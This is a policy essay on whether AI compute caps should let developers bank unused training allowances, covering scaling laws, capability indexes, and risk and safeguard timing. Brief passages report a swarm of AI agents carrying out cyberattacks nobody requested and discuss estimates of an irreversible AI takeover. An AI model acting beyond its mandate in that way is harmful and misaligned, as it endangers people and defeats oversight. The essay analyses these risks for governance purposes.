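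Progress may eventually stop on its own if training runs reach a physical limit on their size, for instance because signals between chips take too long. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests raising a training cap slowly until it passes that limit. The overhang would then disappear without a burst of progress, and any allowances still in the bank would be worthless.

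## How much capability the saved compute would buy

A developer with enough chips could use three years of saved allowances to train a model 2.03 times as large as the cap would otherwise permit. The strongest technical argument against worrying about this is that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. If an advance normally takes ten times the compute, doubling the compute provides less than a third of that advance, and the larger model might be hardly better than its rivals.

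### What a doubling does to a model

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text, and their average error is the pretraining loss. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to small training runs in order to predict the loss of large ones. A common form is

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and a and α are constants. The floor is the part of the text that nobody could predict, so no amount of compute removes it. If α is 0.15, which is in the usual range, multiplying C by 2.03 removes about 10% of the loss above the floor. The next doubling removes 10% of what is left, and so on.

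That is a small gain, but by the same formula, the 0.2 OOM of growth that the cap allows each year removes only about 7% of the loss above the floor. A government that thinks 10% is too little to matter has no obvious reason to hold developers to 7% a year. The logarithm therefore shrinks the pooled model's advantage but doesn't change its size relative to the yearly step.

### From compute to index points

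Developers also get more from each FLOP every year through better algorithms and training data. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some earlier date.

The rate of improvement is highly uncertain. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Most estimates come from small sets of published models, whose training compute is often uncertain. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that one of the essay author's earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast.

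The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. According to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the frontier score rises by 16.6 points a year. If training compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and efficiency by 1 OOM, effective compute grows by 1.5 OOM a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 16.6 / 1.5, or about 11 points, and the pool's extra 0.31 OOM adds 3.4 points.

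The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the range. The last column assumes that training runs have stopped growing, which is closer to how the Epoch AI essay describes the past year. The months show how long the frontier takes to gain the same number of points on its present trend.

| Gain in efficiency | Value of the pool if runs grow by 0.5 OOM a year | Value of the pool if runs do not grow |
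|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 6.4 points (4.6 months) | 17 points (12 months) |
| 10-fold a year | 3.4 points (2.5 months) | 5.1 points (3.7 months) |
| 50-fold a year | 2.3 points (1.7 months) | 3.0 points (2.2 months) |

The top right-hand figure is an outlier, because it would mean that all of the frontier's recent progress came from only a doubling of efficiency. A gain of three to five points is more plausible. That is about the gap between GPT-6 Astra (166) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162) in the scores Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

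A gain of that size would be hard to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the expected gain. A regulator using only the index might be unable to tell a pooled model from one on the permitted path.

If a developer had also bought the saved allowances of four equal rivals, its run would be 10.1 times the permitted size. Under the central assumptions, that would add about 11 points, with a range of 8 to 21. The objection that capability grows only logarithmically with compute is much weaker here.

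### The lead in time depends on what the cap counts

Pooling three years of allowances puts a developer about 1.5 years ahead of a path on which training compute grows by 0.2 OOM a year, assuming training methods don't improve. But a cap on raw FLOP still lets every developer use better methods. If those methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year under the cap, and rivals need only about three months to catch up with the pooled model.

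A cap on effective compute, such as Nardo's training footprint, counts gains from better methods as well as raw compute. At 11 points per OOM, such a cap allows capability to rise by 2.2 points a year. The pooled model's 3.4 points therefore equal the full year and a half of growth under the cap.

Methods might also improve more slowly under a cap, because some algorithms save a larger fraction of the compute in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that these algorithms account for most of the past gains in pretraining. It draws on a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷.

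The paper estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold in total between 2017 and 2025. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. At that slower rate, with a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, effective compute would grow by about 0.48 OOM a year, and the pooled model's lead would become nearly eight months. But the experiments behind these figures used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated them to 10²³.

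### Time horizons

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures capability in a unit that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this measure to compute. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency, and that A improves at a rate

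dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that a developer spends on experiments. The constant β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets the returns to doing more experiments at once.

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the two assumptions, this can happen only if the horizon grows in proportion to some fixed power of effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of time horizons. If OpenAI's spending grows more slowly after about 2028, as the company projects, a model that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

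Whitfill and colleagues checked the fixed power on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points when each combination of model family and test had its own starting level. Correcting for differences in the ratio of training data to model size raised this to 95%. The curve levelled off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive.

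Algorithms improved an estimated 3.5-fold a year. Time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year over the period, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. If training compute did too, the horizon grows roughly with the square root of effective compute. A run with 2.03 times the compute would then lengthen the horizon by about 40%, say from 10 hours to 14, which equals three and a half months of progress at the trend rate of the time.

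*METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons have since been doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7. If this is because horizons now respond more strongly to compute, the pooled model's horizon would be nearly twice the permitted model's. If it is because methods are improving faster, the pooled model's horizon would still be about 40% longer, but rivals would match it in less than two months.

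### Similar loss, different capability

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the loss of their models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70.

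Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and listed the loss of both companies' models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. The two indexes are on different scales at the top, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on AECI and 164 on Epoch AI's index. The table is a selection from the list in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. Each company measured loss on its own text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

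| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scores 12 points higher.

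Ivanov measured the size of this effect in 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with weights anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the frontier of downloadable models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

If it does, a developer that kept an old base model for two years and improved only its later training would gain about 14 points, several times what the pool adds. If the rule counted reinforcement learning compute, though, the developer would need to spend some of its allowance on that training.

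### Two large steps in scale

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is one test of a much larger training run. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither model had the extended reasoning training of o1 and o3. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. If it was ten times GPT-4o's, a doubling added about 3 points, and if it was thirty times, about 2. These multiples are hypothetical, but the results are near the lower end of the earlier estimates.

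GPT-4.5 did not move the frontier, because o1 had already scored 142.5. GPT-4.5's advantage in pretraining lasted much longer. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from the following year. A very large run can therefore put a developer many months ahead in pretraining and still produce a model that is behind overall. But a developer that had planned its run for years would presumably add the best available reinforcement learning, which GPT-4.5 lacked.

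Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025 and was 0.250 for Mythos Preview, its model from April 2026. Some observers inferred from the model's price, about five times higher than before, that it was about five times larger. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, so outsiders cannot calculate the gain per FLOP.

Capability rose faster around that time. A commenter on *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's graph of AECI scores for Anthropic's models and found that the data fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), nostalgebraist dates the break to late 2025, before Mythos, and suspects that Anthropic was getting the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. Scale may have contributed,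 but these comparisons can't isolate its effect.

OpenAI's recent history is closer to banking than either model. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but loss then fell steeply during 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the fall to a backlog that built up while OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the spare compute it had built up. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

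A two-year backlog did produce a burst of progress in loss, but not in the general indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on the discrepancy. When loss began to fall faster in early 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own index broke its trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that progress on this can raise test scores when loss barely moves.

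This is evidence against a large jump from saved pretraining. It is weaker evidence about saved training allowances, because OpenAI kept improving its models by reinforcement learning throughout the lull, and their scores had already risen a long way by the time the new base models arrived. A developer that had saved its whole allowance would have released both kinds of progress together. The burst in loss may also be partly a product of the measurement, a possibility Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI measured loss on only a small set of text from its own code.

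### Smooth averages and abrupt gains

An index averages over many tests, so it can rise smoothly while a model's performance on a particular task changes sharply. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that fails 2% of steps completes the task 13% of the time. If doubling the compute cuts the failure rate per step by a tenth, to 1.8%, the model succeeds 16% of the time. If using ten times the compute cuts the original rate by 29%, it succeeds 24% of the time. Long tasks magnify small improvements, although the gain from a single doubling is still modest.

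Abrupt gains are more worrying when nobody knows where they will come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. As an illustration, suppose important new abilities turn up at random, on average once for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The chance that at least one of them falls in the pool's extra 0.31 OOM is

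1 − e^(−0.31) ≈ 26%

compared with 18% for an ordinary yearly step of 0.2 OOM. With the savings of five developers, the chance is 63%.

By OpenAI's figures, its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If the drop of 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute, doubling the compute would lower the loss by roughly 0.009, to 0.723. That is still well above the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. A pool that allowed ten times the compute would bring the loss to 0.704, almost at the edge of that range. Better methods could change both estimates.

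The exchange rate may also get worse as loss nears its floor. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports Pachocki's warning that nobody knows where the floor is, and that small reductions near it may bring very large gains in intelligence. In that case, loss would flatten while capability kept climbing, and a calculation based on past index points would underestimate the pooled model's capability.

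### Spending the pool on research

A developer could use saved compute for experiments instead of one large run, if its allowance covered both. Banking would then have a quite different effect under the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, which implies that A^β grows each year by an amount proportional to E^λ. If λ is 1, algorithmic efficiency depends only on the total compute that the developer has used for experiments so far, regardless of when it was used, just as warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted.

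A developer that saved its research compute for two years would therefore lose two years of progress and then only catch up. If λ is less than 1, because experiments done at the same time overlap, it would not fully catch up. With λ at 0.5, three years of research compute used in one year produces only 58% as much progress as the same compute spread evenly over three. Large experiments may do better if they reveal algorithms that small ones miss, as Forethought suggests they can.

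Using the saved compute to enlarge a single run also gives a larger immediate return than using it for research. Suppose a final run takes a tenth of a company's research compute. The FLOP needed to double that run would increase the compute for the company's other research by about 11%. If efficiency normally improves 3.5-fold in a year and the gain is proportional to research compute, the extra 11% would raise the improvement to about 3.8-fold. That is a gain of 8%, compared with 103% from enlarging the run. But the research would benefit every later model, though rivals might copy it.

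Much useful research needs little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the FLOP and hardware used in the original experiments for each. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

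Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study counts only the experiments in the final papers, so it misses failed attempts and later tests at full scale, and it does not measure how much each innovation helped. A few innovations that took a lot of compute could matter more than many that took little. The compute used to develop the more demanding innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might restrict research more in future. For now, the result supports the shorter estimates of the pooled model's lead under a cap on raw FLOP, since its rivals would keep finding better methods.

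### Frontier models under 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's recent disclosures raise a more basic doubt about counting compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can evidently lead on capability with a tenth of the compute used for the largest models of early 2026.

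Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. If so, a yearly allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP would not restrain that developer, and an allowance of 10²⁶ rarely would. California's and New York's frontier AI laws also begin to apply at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵. Nardo's ceiling for 2026 would still restrict a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 16 times the ceiling.

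A loose allowance would also let developers bank compute without training less. Suppose a developer uses a tenth of its allowance every year, under a cap that grows by 0.2 OOM a year and reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in year 3. Its unused allowances from the first two years would total 0.93 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Adding the full third-year allowance would permit a run of 1.93 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 19 times the size of its usual run. On the central conversion, that is a gain of about 14 points, with a range of 10 to 27. Most of the gain would come from the loose cap, because the developer could make a run ten times its usual size without any banked compute. Banking would account for the remaining factor of 1.93, or about 3 points.

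The FLOP count of a final training run omits much of the compute that went into the model. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If an allowance counted only the final run, a developer could use its banked allowance to train one very large model, keep it private, and release a series of much smaller models distilled from it, each apparently far below the cap.

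## Whether AI risk follows the level, the size of the step or the time spent

The last premise of the argument against banking is that AI risk depends on how capable the best model is and how quickly developers got there. People who worry about that risk explain it in at least three ways. On the level view, danger begins once a model reaches a certain capability. On the step view, danger comes from large increases in capability, because tests, safeguards and laws take time to catch up. On the time view, risk accumulates over time, at a rate that depends on how capable existing models are. Many people hold a mixture of these views, but banking looks much worse on some of them than on others.

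### Who holds which view

In their own safety frameworks, AI companies mostly tie risk to a model's level of capability. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

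A limit on compute can rest on the same view. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They set the limit low because, as they concede, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* also proposes a hard limit, but it starts at 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a thousand times higher, a difference equal to fifteen years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year.

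Even a company that sets a capability threshold can find it hard to tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI-assisted work doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A document dated the day before had said that Anthropic's newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

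Amodei takes the step view when he calls for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues more exactly that growth should be slow enough for tests to catch each dangerous capability as it emerges, because nobody knows at what point these capabilities will appear.

Tests measure a limited range of ability, and a large step can go past the end of it. On MMLU, a test published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to Understanding AI. Companies have since stopped reporting the score, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't honestly score much above 93%. If a model had gone from the bottom of that range to the top in one step, evaluators would have learned only that its ability was beyond what the test could measure. METR had a similar problem with Claude Mythos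 Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the model could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

Laws take longer to catch up than tests do. Amodei (2026) points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can need several years to act, and that AI can change completely in that time. Safeguards fall behind too. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

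Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a real test of the step view. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made more than half a year's normal progress in two months. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company then declined to release the model publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's testers therefore found the new ability before the public could use it, which counts against the idea that large steps always produce abilities faster than testers can find them. But the public was protected because the company chose to withhold the model.

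The AI Futures Project has put numbers on the view that risk follows the time spent. It proposes, among other things, that governments require each company to keep existential risk below a set level, for example 1% a month. The figure comes from a worked example in which AI developed at full speed would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, this averages roughly 1% a month each. If each company's risk is exactly 1% a month and the risks are independent, the combined chance passes 40% after about 17 months.

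These inputs are illustrative guesses. The group calls 1% a month enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month works out to about 14,000 times that per hour. The group also expects the later months to be more dangerous than the early ones, so the permitted maximum would have to be above the average.

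The monthly risk might climb with capability because the same fault does more harm in a stronger system. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, but did little damage. Amodei argues that a swarm with the same flaws and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. This is a judgement about something that hasn't happened.

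### Five years with and without banking

Each view can be applied to the earlier example of a three-year pool, in which a saver trains nothing until year 3, again assuming that training methods do not improve. The table shows the best model in existence each year, in OOM above the best model of year 0.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saves | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
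| Every developer saves | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| One saves, rivals train to the limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The middle row also describes a single developer so far ahead that nobody else affects the frontier. Its sum is lower than the first row's because two years of saving lower it slightly more than two years with a stronger model raise it. If yearly risk were proportional to the level in OOM, total risk would fall by about 6% when every developer saves.

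The answer is different if models become dangerous at a particular threshold. If that threshold is 0.7 OOM, developers cross it in year 4 without banking and in year 3 with it. Without banking, they also have a year with a model at 0.6 OOM, just below the threshold, before they cross it. If every developer banks, the last model before the crossing is the one from year 0.

The lost year depends on where the line is, though. Universal saving would delay the crossing from year 2 to year 3 if the line were at 0.3, but would bring it forward from year 5 to year 3 if the line were at 0.85. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, universal saving delays the crossing by about ten weeks on average. So someone who believes in a threshold but has no idea where it is cannot object to universal saving because of timing alone. The better objection is that nobody would have studied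 a model just below the line. When only one developer saves, the crossing is never later than it would have been without saving, and it comes five months earlier on average.

The total distance is 1.0 OOM in every row, so if risk depends on the size of the step, banking is harmful only if one large step does more damage than several small ones of the same total length. Smog behaves this way, getting worse when firms bunch their emissions. Suppose safeguards can advance by 0.2 OOM a year, but only as far as the best model available to study. Without banking, each new model arrives 0.2 OOM ahead of the safeguards, which catch up within the year. If everyone banks their allowances, the year 3 model arrives 0.91 OOM ahead, and the safeguards are still 0.4 OOM behind at the end of year 5.

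That result depends heavily on the assumption that people need a model to study. If they could prepare just as well without one, they would use the quiet years to get 0.4 OOM ahead of the existing frontier. The pooled model would then arrive 0.51 OOM beyond the safeguards, which would catch up by the end of year 5.

If risk follows the time spent, the effect of saving allowances depends on how steeply the yearly risk rises with training compute. If the two are proportional, total risk over the five years rises from 24.4 units to 28.2 when everyone saves. If a model of year 0's size carries a 1% risk of disaster a year, the chance of disaster over the five years would rise from 21.6% to 24.5%. The next table gives the change in total risk under several assumptions.

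| Yearly risk rises in proportion to | Every developer saves | One saves, rivals train |
|---|---|---|
| Level in OOM | −6% | +14% |
| Square root of compute | +3% | +11% |
| Compute | +15% | +24% |
| Square of compute | +41% | +46% |

When every developer saves allowances, banking adds risk if a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the yearly risk by more than about 1.8. That condition is not hard to meet, but the added risk stays small unless risk rises much more steeply with compute. The case against banking when everyone saves therefore depends on risk rising steeply, on developers crossing a threshold without first training a model just below it, or on harm from the step itself. A high level of capability is not enough. If rivals keep training while one developer saves, banking adds risk even when risk depends only on the level of capability.

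The evidence is strongest that risk follows the size of the step in capability, since evaluators have reached the limits of their tests and a leading company has paused releases to let its safeguards catch up. These cases show that tests and safeguards have lagged behind capability, but nobody has measured how much harm a given lag causes. Estimates of how steeply risk rises with capability rest largely on opinion.

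### Whether two quiet years are worth having

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a quiet year is more useful at some levels of capability than at others, a difference the comparison so far has ignored. It describes critical windows, when preparation does the most good and the serious danger has not yet begun. For the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended, the window comes when models are close to having dangerous capabilities. Researchers can then experiment on models that show early forms of the problem, and the models are strong enough to help with the research. For unemployment, the window may open just as jobs start to disappear, when voters and politicians can see what is coming.

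Suppose the window in the five-year example runs from 0.3 to 0.7 OOM. Without banking, the frontier spends two years inside it, with models at 0.4 and 0.6. If everyone saves, the frontier spends no time there. It spends the two years of saving at the level of year 0, where time is by assumption less useful. If one developer saves while its rivals train, the frontier spends one year inside the window.

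Amodei similarly thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He considers current models far more informative, and in his second essay he calls the present the ["most treacherous stretch of the journey"](https://darioamodei.com/post/we-must-pace-the-frontier-part-2). He believes an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

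The AI Futures Project also worries that some of its own proposals would slow AI development too early. A rule that fixes the share of compute for capabilities research would add most of its delay while capability is still fairly low. The group would prefer to slow down late, when the risk is higher and stronger models can help with safety work. The problem is more extreme if every developer saves its allowances, because all of the delay then comes before the jump.

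The idea of a window also has limits that favour banking. The slowdown essay accepts that nobody can be sure where a window begins, and that a full pause may be right if preparation becomes little more effective as the danger approaches, or if the danger comes without warning. In those conditions, two years at level 0 would be worth about as much as two years at 0.5. Staying in a window is also risky because it gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model and other developers more time to build their own. The comparison therefore holds only if people use the time well.

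### Why a FLOP is not like a tonne

Warming from carbon dioxide depends on total emissions, whereas frontier capability depends on the largest model trained. The saver's three allowances add up to 8.08 however it uses them, but its largest model uses 3.98 if it trains three models and 8.08 if it trains one.

The harm from one more FLOP depends on which training run it goes into. It raises the frontier a little if it goes into the largest run but not if it goes into a model far below the frontier, although it may still make that model more useful to a criminal.

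Risk also depends on what the computation is used to train. Keep the Future Human describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and argues that the most acute dangers come from systems that are highly capable, very general and able to act on their own. By this reasoning, a model that only predicts protein shapes is much less dangerous than a general agent trained with the same number of FLOP.

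The date of training matters because methods improve. Scher and colleagues warn that models trained at their fixed limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time a treaty takes effect. Tenobrus of METR, in a reaction to Pachocki's essay quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, would base pacing on perplexity rather than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

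A regulator could try to account for when allowances are used by applying an exchange ratio to saved ones, as Leiby and Rubin proposed for pollution. If methods became twice as efficient every year, an allowance saved for two years would cover a quarter of its original FLOP. This would cancel the gain from better methods, but a developer could still combine its reduced allowances with the current one to train a model above the permitted path.

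### Why a trained model persists

Carbon dioxide and trained models both last, but this makes timing matter less for emissions and more for models. Shifting emissions from one year to another leaves the eventual stock of carbon dioxide the same, whereas a model that arrives early adds years in which the world has a system of that strength.

In the five-year example, a model at 0.9 OOM or above exists for one year without banking and for three years with it. If thieves had a 10% chance each year of stealing the best model, banking would raise their chance of getting one that strong from 10% to 27%. A stolen model is a file, so it costs almost nothing to copy and is easy to send across borders.

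Keep the Future Human adds that a system is very hard to roll back once people have deployed it, especially after others have built equally capable ones. A developer that has spent heavily on a model will also be under heavy pressure to use it. It is therefore risky to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe. A developer that put three years of saved allowances into one training run would lose more if the model went unused.

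Persistence depends partly on engineering, though. The same work describes chips that run a model only with a licence that must be renewed frequently, so a regulator could shut the model down by withholding the licence. If every suitable chip worked this way, even a stolen copy would be of little use. But developers would have to run their models on such chips from the start, and older chips without the lock could still run a model without a licence.

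### Testing a long run on the way

A developer can save a copy of a model partway through training, called a checkpoint, and test it. The developer can therefore monitor a pooled run as it moves from the old frontier to the new one. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a run.

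Anthropic has since rebuilt the policy around regular reports and dated goals. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before the company uses a model internally. The report also lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

Tests during training would catch some dangers that a test of the finished model would catch too late, but they would leave little time to respond. Suppose the pooled run of 8.08 units takes 60 days at a constant speed. It matches the compute of the year 0 model after about a week, reaches four times as much on day 30 and finishes a month later. Under the growth cap, the same fourfold increase would take three years.

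Safety work rarely fits into a gap of three weeks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one project that took seven and a half months, even though it finished ahead of schedule. In February 2026 the company set out to build an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as well as hundreds of outside testers had. It reached that goal on 6 October.

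A developer could stop the run at each checkpoint and use the chips for something else while evaluators worked. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. If the pooled run stopped for seven and a half months at each 0.2 OOM above the year 0 model, four stops would extend it from two months to more than two and a half years. A rule requiring such long stops, rather than just tests, would restore much of the gradual growth that banking removes.

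Checkpoints are also incomplete evidence about the finished model. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so evaluators would have some warning. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect later gains from reinforcement learning. Evaluators could give each checkpoint a short version of that training, but they might miss abilities that appear only in the full version.

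Few people ever see a checkpoint. Under steady growth, software companies, schools and legislators would spend years dealing with the intermediate models and would find problems that no evaluator had thought to test for. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes, who would have employee-like access to training as well as to finished models, could warn the public about a checkpoint, but they couldn't give the public several years of experience with it.

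### Harms that depend on use

Some of the harm from AI depends little on how capable the most advanced models are. Criminals can write scam messages with ordinary models, and an extra million messages do about the same harm whichever year they are sent. The comparison with carbon emissions works fairly well for this kind of misuse. But it doesn't fall while a developer saves training allowances, or rise much when the developer uses them, because criminals already have models that are good enough.

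Job loss also depends on how widely employers use AI. The slowdown essay would address it mainly through a tax on use that rises with the model's capability, because it expects the most capable systems to replace workers and weaker ones to assist them. If employment figures did not support this, it would drop the link to capability. The essay reserves hard caps for harms that may jump suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, and favours taxes for harms that grow smoothly.

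Timing still matters for jobs. Suppose employers can hire a million displaced people a year. If AI displaces a million people in each of three years, all of them find work within the year, but if it displaces all three million in the third year, two million are still looking at the end of it. A pooled model could concentrate job losses in this way if it made many jobs replaceable at once, although companies usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, which would spread the losses out.

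These harms are a good reason for governments to regulate use as well as training. Banking training allowances would still be unsafe, because a growth cap on training is mainly meant to limit the dangers that come with more capable models.

### Rivals who are already there

A model trained with pooled allowances is a jump only if nobody else has one as good. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months, and thinks China would take roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months.

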